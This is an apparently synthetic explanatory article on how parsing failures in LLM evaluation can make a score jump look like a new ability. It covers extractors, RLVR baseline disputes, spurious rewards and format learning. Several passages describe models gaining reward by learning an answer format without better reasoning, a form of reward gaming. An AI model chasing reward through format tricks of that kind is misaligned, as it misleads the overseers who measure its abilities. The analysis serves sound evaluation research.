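# When a model learns the answer format and the score jumps: parsing failures mistaken for new abilities

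## How generated text becomes a measured success rate

In the evaluation of language models, a parsing failure occurs when a scoring program cannot find an answer that the model's text contains. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a key of correct answers. To compare the model's text with the key, a program called the extractor pulls out a short answer, such as a letter or a number. It usually searches in an expected place, for instance after the words "The answer is". If the model put the right answer somewhere else, most scoring code gives it the same zero as a wrong answer.

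Missing right answers because of their format is a problem in any evaluation, and it can mislead researchers who follow a score over the course of training. A model may give right answers for a long time in a form that the extractor does not read, then learn the expected form quite quickly. The score jumps, and on a chart the jump looks like a new ability. We call a sharp rise like this an apparent onset until its cause is known.

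### One question, from prompt to score

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), a study of how training changes where models write their answers, illustrates the problem with two outputs for one question. The question comes from ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions with lettered options. The model has to give Anna's average speed over a 100-metre run. The options are 2, 5, 20 and 25 m/s, and the correct answer is B, 5 m/s.

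The evaluator's code first builds a prompt by putting the question and the options into a template, often with an instruction about the form of the answer. Lyu's instruction asks for a single letter inside `\boxed{}`, a command that draws a frame around its contents in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics. Mathematics datasets use this command to mark final answers.

The model then writes until it produces a stop signal or hits a token limit that the evaluator has set. A low limit alone can ruin a score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and changed only the limit. Accuracy was 0.08% at 8 tokens and 93.18% at 1,024 tokens. With the 8-token limit, almost every output broke off before the model reached an answer, so no extractor could have found one.

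An extractor can miss an answer even when the text is complete. One of Lyu's two models ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The other ends with "Anna's average speed is `\boxed{B}`." An extractor that reads only the box returns B for the second ending and nothing for the first.

The code then compares the extracted answer with the key. This is trivial for letters. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) point out in *BERT-as-a-Judge* that "2.00" and "2$" should count as the same answer, so the code has to normalise numbers and free text before comparing them. Here both models got Anna's speed right, but the one whose extracted answer is B gets a one, and the one whose result is empty gets a zero. The benchmark score is the average of these ones and zeros over all questions.

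A model's answer convention is the form in which it writes its final answer, such as `\boxed{B}`, "The answer is B", or "#### 42" (the GSM8K convention). A strict extractor accepts only one requested form, while a lenient extractor also accepts others. The training toolkit XTuner has both kinds for GSM8K. Its strict rule takes the last number that follows four hash marks and, according to a code comment, "also tests the formatting of the model". Its lenient rule takes the last number in the text.

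A lenient extractor that takes the last number in a response can still be wrong, because that number may be a page number or a check on the working. An extractor should be judged by whether it recovers the committed answer, the one a careful human reader would say the response finally gives. No short rule does this every time, and the choice of rule can change the score greatly. Verma scored one fixed set of Qwen3-8B outputs on GSM8K with three plausible extractors and got 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%.

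### Where the forms come from

Whether a model boxes its answer depends partly on the prompt and partly on its training. Lyu's prompt asked both models for the box, so the prompt alone can't explain why one used it and the other didn't.

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, only to predict the next token. This pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has had no particular training in following requests. During and after pretraining, developers save copies of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each copy is a checkpoint, and a training curve is a series of scores from successive checkpoints. In most pipelines, the next step is instruction tuning, which trains the model further on requests paired with good replies. The model also learns habits of layout from these examples.

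In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes attempts at problems, mostly in mathematics and code, a program checks each answer, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The program has to find an answer before checking it, so the reward includes its own extractor. In XTuner's code, an output without an extractable answer gets no reward. A model can therefore get more reward by learning the answer format, even on problems it could already solve. Lyu's plain sentence comes from a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the boxed answer comes from a model that other researchers trained from it with RLVR.

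Evaluators can also show the model the answer format with a few-shot prompt, which puts a few solved examples before the question. A base model, trained only to continue text, tends to continue the pattern. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating base models, fixes five hand-picked examples for each task and balances them across the answer letters, so that they don't include, say, four A's and one B.

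When a question lists its options, evaluators can avoid free text in two ways. One question from Gu and colleagues is what the Earth's core is mostly made of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In the multiple-choice formulation, the prompt shows the options with the labels A to D, and the evaluator scores the model's choice of label, often by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the four letters. In the cloze formulation, the prompt leaves the options out. The evaluator puts the text of each option after "Answer:" in turn and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability.

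Cloze scoring needs a correction, because a longer answer has more tokens and so tends to get a lower probability. One correction divides the answer's log-probability by its length. Another compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a bare "Answer:", which helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase. Neither correction works for a question with the option "none of the above", which makes no sense when the prompt leaves out the other options.

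Neither formulation needs an extractor to search through prose, but the multiple-choice version still requires the model to know that a letter stands for an option and that a letter belongs after "Answer:". Strong models nevertheless score higher with labelled options than with cloze scoring. Gu and colleagues compare two published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama-3 8B, 78.6% with labelled options and 60.2% with cloze scoring, both reported under what looks like the same benchmark name.

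### Accuracy as extraction rate times correctness

Take N outputs. The extractor finds an answer, right or wrong, in R of them, and C of those answers match the key. If outputs without an extracted answer count as wrong, accuracy is C/N, and

C/N = (R/N) × (C/R), or accuracy = q × u.

Here q is the extraction rate, the share of outputs in which the extractor finds an answer, and u is the share of extracted answers that are correct. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) uses this identity to study RLVR and rightly calls it "descriptive, not causal". The identity holds for any model and any extractor. If accuracy rises, q or u must have risen, but the identity doesn't show what caused the change.

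Suppose a model answers 60% of items correctly at every checkpoint, and the format of an answer is independent of whether it is correct, so u is always 60%. At a checkpoint where the extractor can read 5% of the outputs, the score is 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%. At a later checkpoint, where it can read 95%, the score is 57%. The score has increased nineteenfold, although the model answers no more questions correctly than before.

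Progress can also look sudden when a metric counts a long answer as correct only if every part is right. On ten-digit sums, a steady rise in per-digit accuracy from 80% to 97% can then appear as a leap from 11% to 74%. The answers really do improve in this case, but the metric exaggerates how suddenly. With a parsing failure, the score can jump even if the answers haven't changed.

Real pairs of models can come close to the invented case. In a pilot run on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test over 57 subjects, Lyu's extractor read 54.8% of the outputs of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 75.8% of the outputs of its RLVR successor. Of the answers it read, 55.8% were right for the base model and 56.7% for the successor. Overall accuracy, the product of the two rates, therefore rose from 30.6% to 43.0%. With u held at its starting value of 55.8%, the higher extraction rate accounts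 for 11.7 of the 12.4 points gained.

Those points may reflect more than a change of format. This extractor was fairly lenient. It accepted a boxed letter, "the answer is B" and several similar phrases, yet it found nothing in 45% of the base model's outputs. Lyu interprets most of the gain as the model learning to state an answer at all. A user would surely notice that improvement, but q alone cannot separate it from a mere change of wording.

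The assumption that form and correctness are independent does a lot of work in the invented example, and there is little reason to expect it to hold. A model may box its answer when a question resembles the mathematics it trained on and ramble otherwise. It may run out of tokens on exactly the problems that need the most steps. The readable outputs are then not a random sample, and u is not the model's correctness over all outputs. If v is the share of unread outputs whose committed answer is right, then

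correctness over all outputs = q × u + (1 − q) × v,

provided that the extractor never picks out something the model did not mean as its answer. The benchmark reports the first term and leaves out the second.

Lyu's data allow an estimate of these quantities for one set of outputs. Separate language models read 1,120 responses from base models, without seeing the answer key or the extractor's result, and reported which option each response gave as its answer. The extractor had found an answer in 941 of the responses, so q was 84%. Its accuracy over all 1,120 was 53.7%, which puts u at about 64%. Among the 179 responses in which it found no answer, the option reported by the readers was correct 39.1% of the time, so these responses were less accurate than the rest but far from all wrong. By the readers' count, the base models were right on 60.0% of all responses, which means the official score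 was too low and u was too high. No person has checked the readers' reports, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

Large instruction-tuned models can also have a low q. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues asked 36 instruction-tuned models to end each response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. On mathematics problems without listed options, Llama-3 70B got the format wrong more than 60% of the time, and they estimate that parsing failures alone lowered its accuracy by 29 points. On multiple-choice questions, many of the medium-sized and large models had almost no failures. The extraction rate depends on the combination of model, task, prompt and extractor.

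The extraction rate also depends on how the extractor is programmed. Lyu examined nine extractors from public code and found five different behaviours when no answer pattern matches. Some return nothing, while others return an empty string, the word "[invalid]", a run of punctuation, or the model's entire response. If a log counts every returned string as an extracted answer, an extractor that returns the entire response always has an extraction rate of 100%, and its parsing failures are included in u, where they look like wrong answers.

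### What to do with the outputs the extractor could not read

When some outputs have no readable answer, an evaluator can count them as wrong or drop them. Both choices are common, and there are arguments for each.

*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unparseable answers and missing outputs as wrong. This keeps the number of items the same for every model and stops a model from improving its score by declining hard questions. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes such failures from scoring. Its manual check of 500 responses put the failure rate at 1.3%. The failures were contradictory answers, answers buried in thousands of tokens, and endless repetition of a character. The paper argues that these are faults of the model rather than the parser, and uses this to justify leaving them out. That seems backwards, because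 a failure caused by the model would naturally count against it.

Counting unparseable replies as errors hardly matters when they make up 1.3% of the total, but it starts to matter when some models produce many more of them than others. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset for sorting documents into sixteen categories, scores replies this way and acknowledges that doing so mixes up classification with instruction-following. On 38,377 documents, gpt-oss-20b gave 9 unparseable replies and Mistral 7B gave 2,771. When the audit excluded the affected documents, Mistral's accuracy rose by about three points, but the ranking of its prompts stayed the same.

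The extraction rate may rise from near zero to near one during training, in which case the choice determines the shape of the training curve. The table continues the invented example of a model that is right on 60% of items throughout training.

| Treatment of unread outputs | Score when 5% are readable | Score when 95% are readable |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 3% | 57% |
| Drop, form independent of correctness | 60% | 60% |
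| Drop, easy items become readable first | 90% | 60% |
| Guess at random among four options | 27% | 58% |
| Lowest and highest possible correctness | 3% to 98% | 57% to 62% |

Counting unread outputs as wrong produces the false onset. The curve follows q, and the reader takes it for knowledge.

Dropping unreadable outputs gives the true flat line if form and correctness are independent. If instead the model first learns to format its answers on easy items, so that nine in ten of the early readable outputs are right, the curve falls from 90% to 60% and the model seems to get worse. Selection in the other direction can produce a rise. The early points are also noisy. If only 5% of outputs on a 500-item benchmark are readable, the score is based on 25 outputs and has a standard error of about 10 points. Dropping outputs can also hide a real change. A model that used to trail off before reaching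 a conclusion and now finishes its answers has improved, but a score computed only over finished answers may not reflect that improvement.

Random guessing is rarer. *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, picks a random option when a model gives no answer. I would call this the most misleading choice for a training curve if the extraction rate isn't reported alongside it, because the false onset then starts near 25%, where a model that knows nothing would also start.

 

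The last row of the table uses a method from *AMEL* (2026), a study of how accumulated messages sway models' judgments, in which 28.4% of one model's replies were unparseable. *AMEL* filled in every unparseable reply with one extreme value, then with the opposite one, and recomputed the result each time. For accuracy, this means counting all unparseable outputs as wrong, then counting them all as right. The two resulting scores are five points apart at the late checkpoint but span almost the whole scale at the early one, so the early score provides almost no evidence of what the model knew.

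An output can also go unread for several different reasons. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) argues against treating all zeros as equivalent, and separates outputs that hit the token limit before a final answer from the rest. Among 300 paired runs of a DeepSeek model on mathematics problems, five ended that way with a limit of 2,048 tokens and none with 8,192. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, excludes 38 of its 7,952 results and lists the causes. An outdated clause in one of the benchmark's items accounts for 28, and others come from provider timeouts or replies that the scorer could not parse. Excluding a timeout is reasonable because it is no evidence about the model, whereas a reply that breaks the requested format is something the model did.

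For a training curve, counting unread outputs as wrong is the better default, as long as the extraction rate, q, appears next to the score at every checkpoint. Readers can then divide the score by q to get u, the accuracy on the outputs that were read. If only u is reported, they can't tell how many outputs it was calculated from.

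## Three views of what a sudden rise in a parsed score shows

Researchers disagree about what it means when the extraction rate and the score rise together. Some think the model could already answer the questions and has only learned where to write its answers. Others think at least part of the rise is a real gain in ability. Still others count giving a readable answer as part of the ability, because people and software can't use an answer they can't find.

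Most of the argument concerns RLVR. In 2025 several papers reported gains from it that seemed too large for the training behind them.

### The model could already do it

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this case in an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 May 2025. They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. One reported gains from random rewards, another from training on a single problem, and three from rewarding the model for being confident. These gains were surprising because the training contained so little to learn from. Chandak and colleagues concluded that the gains had been measured from baseline scores that were too low.

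One review compared the starting score that each reinforcement learning paper reported for its model, before training, with the official figure from the model's developer, Qwen, or with a standardised re-evaluation by other researchers. Most of the papers had reported a starting score well below the outside figure. In quite a few cases, the model scored worse after reinforcement learning than the starting model did in a proper evaluation.

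The papers report only some of their settings, so the essay's explanations are partly guesses. Some papers may have used the wrong answer format or parsed responses badly. Others may have used a poor sampling temperature, which controls how random each token choice is, or a different token limit from the official evaluation. Leaving solved examples out of the prompt would also lower the score of a base model that hasn't learned the format.

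Only some of these faults are parsing failures, so the essay's claim extends beyond parsing. Chandak and colleagues argue that better prompts and settings could have produced the same gains without changing the weights, and that training which mainly teaches a model to cope with the evaluation format hasn't taught it new reasoning.

They concede that the comparison is unfair in one respect, because Qwen's official figures come from few-shot prompts while some of the scores after training come from prompts without examples. They argue that a method credited with better reasoning should at least beat a handful of worked examples, which are easy to add.

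The paper *Spurious Rewards* trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several deliberately poor rewards and measured the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems with free-form answers. A short review by Graphcore Research, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, gives the model's starting score as 49.4% and the corrected score as 64.3%, and estimates how much of each gain remains after the correction.

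| What the training rewarded | Reported gain, in points | Graphcore Research's estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Any response with a box in it | 16.4 | about 0 |
| Responses chosen at random | 21.4 | about 5 |
| Only incorrect answers | 24.6 | about 10 |
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 15 |

The format explanation predicts the box-only result. The model could learn only to box its answers from that reward, and the correction removes the whole gain.

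But the subtraction makes the large assumption that a better evaluation would raise only the untrained model's score. It adds 15 points to the score before training and leaves the score after training as the paper reported it. If better prompts and parsing added 15 points to both, the original gain would stand. Checking this requires running the same evaluation on both models. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained weights and individual outputs, which would make this possible. Their comparison gives good reason to distrust the reported gains, but it can't show that the training did nothing.

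*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. It repeated the training with random and incorrect rewards, and also tested the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B without its chat template, the markup that formats a request as a turn in a conversation. The trained model's score only converged to what the original model achieved without the template, so most of the apparent gain was adaptation to the template. The instruction-tuned version gained very little from the same training, which fits this explanation because it had already learned to handle requests in that format.

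"Could already do it" may also mean that the model had seen the problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty rewards in RLVR, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition exam. If a model remembers the answers, better formatting lets the parser read them, and neither the low score nor the high one measures its mathematical ability well.

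#### How the criticised researchers dealt with the problem

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, acknowledges that papers report different baselines because models are sensitive to prompts, but maintains that the results hold across several prompts. It also reports that a prompt made of LaTeX's meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt.

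That gain required no training and is almost as large as the 21.4 points from random rewards, so the team's experiment supports Chandak and colleagues on this point. But parsing may not explain the whole gain. The team also added "Let's solve this using Python" to the prompt, and the same model's score rose by 15.0 points. Asking for Python probably changes how the model works through a problem, and there is no obvious reason it would make the model put its final answer in a box.

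The version of *Spurious Rewards* listed for the 2026 ICML conference still reports the 21.4-point gain from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. It attributes the random-reward gain to clipping, which limits how much one training update can change the model, and argues that clipping tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned by writing code without running it, and the share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90%. On this account, the model had the ability before training, but training changed how it worked through problems as well as its answer format.

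*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question and lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model as possible explanations. Researchers who favour the last explanation find the clipping bias too small to provide a signal and have seen similar gains outside the Qwen family.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), one of the confidence papers, accepts part of the criticism. It says that its Qwen2.5-Math models began with scores at or near zero because they often struggled to follow instructions, and that this made their improvement look large. It also reports strong gains on models that followed instructions well from the start. These gains are the better results to argue about because formatting failures are less likely to explain them.

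### The rise is at least partly a real gain

If a model was already writing correct answers outside the box, a grader that ignores the box should find them. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), another of the seven papers, checked this on its own model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem and saved checkpoints during training. They scored the MATH-500 outputs with the usual extractor, then asked a larger language model, QwQ-32B, whether each response contained the correct answer in any form.

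| Training step | Responses with a box | Correct by the extractor | Correct by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% | 57.2% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% | 74.6% |

When QwQ-32B is used to read every checkpoint, the gain from formatting is about zero. The extractor's scores look like a typical parsing artefact because they nearly double in 60 steps as more answers appear in boxes. But reading the starting checkpoint's outputs with QwQ-32B did not reveal a large set of correct answers that the extractor had missed, and the number of answers QwQ-32B marks correct rises just as steeply as the extractor's score.

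About 40% of the untrained model's MATH-500 responses ended in repetition, which can keep a response from reaching a final answer. Training a model to finish its answers is an improvement users would notice, but a smaller one than teaching it to reason.

In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded format alone, using a training set of 1,209 problems. The score rose from 36.0% to 65.0%, compared with 73.6% when they rewarded correct answers. The QwQ-32B readings are evidence against treating the first 29 points as a format gain and the remaining 8.6 as a reasoning gain. The untrained model's responses contained correct answers to only about 36% of the problems, so rewarding format alone must have led the model to produce many correct answers that weren't there before.

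The paper also tested a prompt containing the single training problem and a solution the model had generated, without training the model. This prompt raised the 1.5B model to 59.0% and the 7B model from 51.0% to 75.4%, most of the way to the 79.2% it reached with RLVR. Qwen's own four examples brought the 7B model only to 59.2%. So a good prompt could produce most of the gain from training for the larger model, as Chandak and colleagues would expect, but a researcher who tried only Qwen's examples would have missed this.

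#### Whether RLVR rewards correct reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious argument for a real gain. It responds to an influential claim by Yue and colleagues (2025) that RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. That claim is based on Pass@K, a measure that counts a question as solved if any of the model's K attempts is correct. RLVR models do better on one attempt, but with enough attempts their base models catch up and sometimes overtake them.

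Wen and colleagues object that many attempts also mean many lucky guesses. Every answer on AIME is an integer from 0 to 999, and a model with 1,024 tries can reach the correct one through flawed reasoning. They therefore introduce CoT-Pass@K, which counts a question as solved only if at least one attempt has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought (CoT), the working a model writes before its answer.

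They also explain why a reward that never looks at the working could still improve it. The usual algorithm, GRPO, takes a group of attempts at one problem and computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In an invented group of eight attempts, four have sound working, and three of those reach the correct answer. The other four have unsound working, and one is correct by luck. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct attempt gets +1 and each incorrect attempt gets −1. The attempts with sound working average +0.5, and those with unsound working average −0.5. The update therefore favours sound working on average, even though it also rewards the lucky guess. This requires only that sound working leads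 to the correct answer more often than unsound working does, which Wen and colleagues expect of a model with enough knowledge and logic from pretraining.

The same arithmetic favours boxes. Suppose all eight attempts are equally well reasoned and six reach the correct answer, three inside a box and three outside. If the reward program reads only boxes, it rewards three attempts. If four of the eight attempts are boxed, those four average about +0.77 and the others about −0.77, although the boxed attempts are no better reasoned. The theory gives good reason to think RLVR can improve reasoning, but it doesn't show how much of a particular rise came from reasoning.

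Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it on about 17,000 mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the reasoning in each attempt several times. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model caught up with the trained model under Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead under CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended.

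A change of format doesn't easily explain this. The base model caught up under Pass@K, so the extractor must have found correct answers in its outputs, and the judge then rejected the working behind them. Format could still contribute at small K, because an attempt with sound working but an unreadable answer fails on both measures. The judge is also a fairly small language model and may be more likely to accept neatly laid out working. To check for errors, the researchers inspected cases where the two measures differed, and they agreed with the judge's rejections.

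The training made less difference on two other benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model could solve most of their competition problems given enough attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. Wen and colleagues suggest that MATH-500 and AMC23 were too easy or already in the training data, and that Minerva was too different from the integer-answer problems used in training. These explanations are reasonable, but the evidence for better mathematical reasoning still comes mainly from two small exams.

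Their results on code are harder to dismiss because random guessing hardly ever produces a working program. They compared two 7B models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where a test program runs the model's code. The model with additional RLVR training solved more problems on most versions of the benchmark, even when both models had many attempts. It was trained from a distilled model, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so the comparison provides little evidence about base models.

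They also trained other models on worked solutions from successive RLVR checkpoints. Models trained on solutions from after RLVR scored higher on tests than those trained on solutions from before it, which the researchers take as a sign of better reasoning. This result also calls for caution, because a model trained on well-formatted solutions will learn the format too.

#### An older case from pretraining

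The same dispute arose over pretraining. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same kind of data. They plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Accuracy on MMLU stayed near 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options, until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Scores on the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval and two versions of GSM8K began to climb at about the same loss.

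Other researchers had argued that such thresholds appear because accuracy counts a near miss as wrong. To test this, Du and colleagues tried continuous measures on MMLU and C-Eval, including the probability the model gave to the correct option, but the threshold remained. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. This score fell before the threshold, but they warn that a lower Brier score needn't mean better answers. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random with complete confidence averages 1.5, and it could halve that to 0.75 by giving every option 25%, without learning any answers.

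Format problems can affect continuous measures too. If the measure uses the probabilities of the answer letters, as is common for MMLU, a model that has learned a fact but can't connect it with a letter will stay near 25%.

RACE, a reading comprehension test, is a more useful comparison. Its prompts resemble those of MMLU, with lettered questions and solved examples, yet scores on RACE improved from the start. If the models had failed to understand lettered options, they should have stalled on RACE as well. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is harder because its questions need broad knowledge, while a RACE question comes with a passage that contains the answer. This is a plausible hypothesis, but a model might also handle lettered options when the passage makes the answer obvious and lose track of them when it has to recall a fact. To separate these possibilities, an evaluator has to test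 the same knowledge without lettered options.

### A readable answer is part of the ability

The third view treats following the requested format as part of the task, whereas the first two separate the format from the answer and count only the answer. For many uses, the format matters too. If a program grades thousands of exam scripts by the letter in a box, a response that explains the correct option in its fourth paragraph fails. A person who has to search through a page of repetition for a number also has reason to complain. On this view, a model that learns to report its results as requested has become better at the task.

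The view is most convincing where the starting model gave no answer. In Lyu's pilot on MMLU, most of the gain came from such outputs. A human reading the base model's text would have found hardly more answers than the extractor did, so it would be odd to say that only the measurement had failed.

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) also treat format as a goal in its own right. They propose a separate term for it in the training reward, because training for long reasoning can make models worse at following instructions. They add that models tend to overfit to the few constraints a program can check and have trouble with unfamiliar ones. A model that has learned to box its answers may therefore have learned only that habit, not the general ability to answer in whatever format the user wants.

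Their data also show that models can start answering far more questions without getting better at the ones they already answered. On a set of factual questions, they counted the items for which each model gave no extractable answer, and compared accuracy on the items that all models of the same size had attempted. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 items without an answer, a version fine-tuned on reasoning examples left 76, and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Accuracy on the shared items hardly changed, at 17.4%, 17.5% and 17.1% respectively.

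Tu and colleagues treat the missing answers as abstentions. When a model is right less than a fifth of the time, "I don't know" is often the best response, and replacing it with a confident wrong answer makes the model less useful. The pattern doesn't always hold. From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, missing answers fell from 480 to 81 and accuracy on shared items rose from 27.5% to 34.6%.

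#### Competence and performance

The main theoretical objection to counting format as ability comes from linguistics and psychology. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, a child who understands number may fail a counting test because the instructions are too long to remember. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands, and a test with heavy demands can underestimate the ability it is meant to measure.

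Hu and Frank (2024) apply this idea to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Answer formats are a clear example of such a demand, since a school science benchmark isn't meant to measure whether a model can put a letter in a box. If these demands lower the scores of weaker models more, they also distort comparisons. A training curve will then rise partly because the model knows more and partly because the test's extra requirements no longer lower its score.

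The distinction has a weakness because nobody observes competence directly, so someone can always claim that a failing model knew the answer and that some demand of the test hid it. That claim needs evidence, such as a correct answer in the text the parser missed or success on an easier version of the test. Chandak and colleagues offer the second kind of evidence when they point to better scores from the same weights.

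Which notion matters depends on what the score is used to conclude. A company choosing a model for an automated pipeline cares about performance in that pipeline, so a format improvement is worth paying for. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has a dangerous skill cares about competence, since someone misusing an answer can read it even if it isn't in the required format. Claims about reasoning or knowledge also concern competence. If a paper reports that training on mathematics improved a model's knowledge of law, users' preference for readable answers is not evidence for that claim.

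### The points in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether the unread text already contained the correct answer. In the one-example experiment, QwQ-32B found almost no hidden correct answers on MATH-500, but in Lyu's multiple-choice sample, the unread responses gave the correct option more often than guessing would explain. This difference is understandable because a model can easily state a lettered option in an ordinary sentence, while a model that starts repeating itself halfway through a calculation may never state a result.

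Researchers also disagree about how much of the gain remains when the same extractor parses both models' outputs, and about what the remaining gain shows. Lyu found that 82% of the gain disappeared for four pairs of 7B models and about 2% for one 32B pair, so neither side can generalize. Wen and colleagues would look for better reasoning in the remaining gain. Chandak and colleagues would ask whether a better prompt could have produced it without training. Testing that requires new outputs from the base model under that prompt, so re-parsing stored outputs isn't enough.

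The format explanation becomes much stronger if the answers the parser couldn't read were already correct before the format changed. In the one-example run, boxed responses and correct answers increased together for 60 steps. The score then rose another four points after the share of boxed responses had levelled off. This later gain is hard to attribute to boxing, but it is small compared with the earlier one.

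Finally, the checks may be wrong. QwQ-32B, the DeepSeek judge and Lyu's readers are all language models and can make errors. Fixed rules can fail too. In a pilot using Lyu's fixed extractor, Llama-3.1-8B scored 19 points lower after RLVR. The training had moved answers away from the places the extractor searched, so a tool meant to treat both models alike penalised the trained one for its format.

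## Evidence from pretraining checkpoints: the same knowledge asked for in different formats

The best-known apparent onset of an ability in pretraining is on MMLU. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected published scores for the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla model families. Models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues thought this could mean that answering knowledge questions across many subjects requires a model above a certain size.

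They also considered whether the scoring was responsible. An exact-match metric can hide gradual progress, but they pointed out that scores also rise suddenly on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option. This is evidence against the metric being too coarse, although the small models may still have known some of the answers and been unable to connect them with letters.

Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. With checkpoints of a single model, an evaluator can look more closely by going back to a checkpoint from before the score rose and testing the same knowledge in another format.

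### Scores at zero and scores at chance

A model's score before the jump is a clue to the cause. If the extractor can't read the model's outputs, the score is near 0%. If the model writes valid letters that have nothing to do with the options, it scores about 25% on four-option questions. A model that always answers "A" also scores 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters.

Answer extraction can fail only when the model writes free text. If the evaluator instead compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, one of them always counts as the answer, so the extraction rate is 100%.

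A small formula shows how these failures combine. Let q be the extraction rate, k the share of questions whose answer the model knows, and b the share of those known answers that it connects with the right letter. If the model guesses evenly on everything else, and readability doesn't depend on the question, then

score = q × (k × b + (1 − k × b) / 4).

The table applies it to five checkpoints of an invented model.

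| Checkpoint | q | k | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: writes no readable letter | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2: writes a letter half the time, unrelated to the options | 50% | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 3: always writes a letter, unrelated to the options | 100% | 40% | 0% | 25% |
| 4: connects every known answer with its letter | 100% | 40% | 100% | 55% |
| 5: has learned more answers | 100% | 60% | 100% | 70% |

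Between the first and third checkpoints, the model's knowledge quadruples, but the score rises only because more outputs contain a letter. At the fourth checkpoint, the score rises by 30 points even though the model has learned no new answers. The score doesn't depend on k while b is zero, so everything the model has learned so far shows up in the score at once when it learns what the letters are for.

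A score near 0% on four-option questions probably means the output was unreadable, because even a model that knew nothing would score about 25% if it answered in letters. A score of 25% is ambiguous, because the model may know nothing (k = 0) or may know a good deal but be unable to use the letters (b = 0). The small models in the 2022 report scored at about the level of guessing, so unreadable output is an unlikely explanation, but either of the other two is possible.

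### Eighty runs of the same training

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, got scores at both levels in one experiment. They took the base model Qwen2.5-0.5B and reset its last attention layer and its output head, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, to random values. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions. They did 80 runs for each mixture, each with a different random seed and therefore different starting values in the reset parts.

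When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs ended near 0% on MMLU. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near 0% and the other at 25% or higher. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around chance or better. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B consistently scored at or above chance at 10%, and its runs split into two groups only at smaller shares of MMLU questions.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the scores near 0% to format failure. They think the models in the upper group reliably produce a valid letter, and that those scoring above 25% have also recovered some knowledge. Their explanation fits the scores, since a model that answered every question with a letter could hardly score near zero. But they infer the format failure from the scores, when an extraction rate for each run would have shown it directly.

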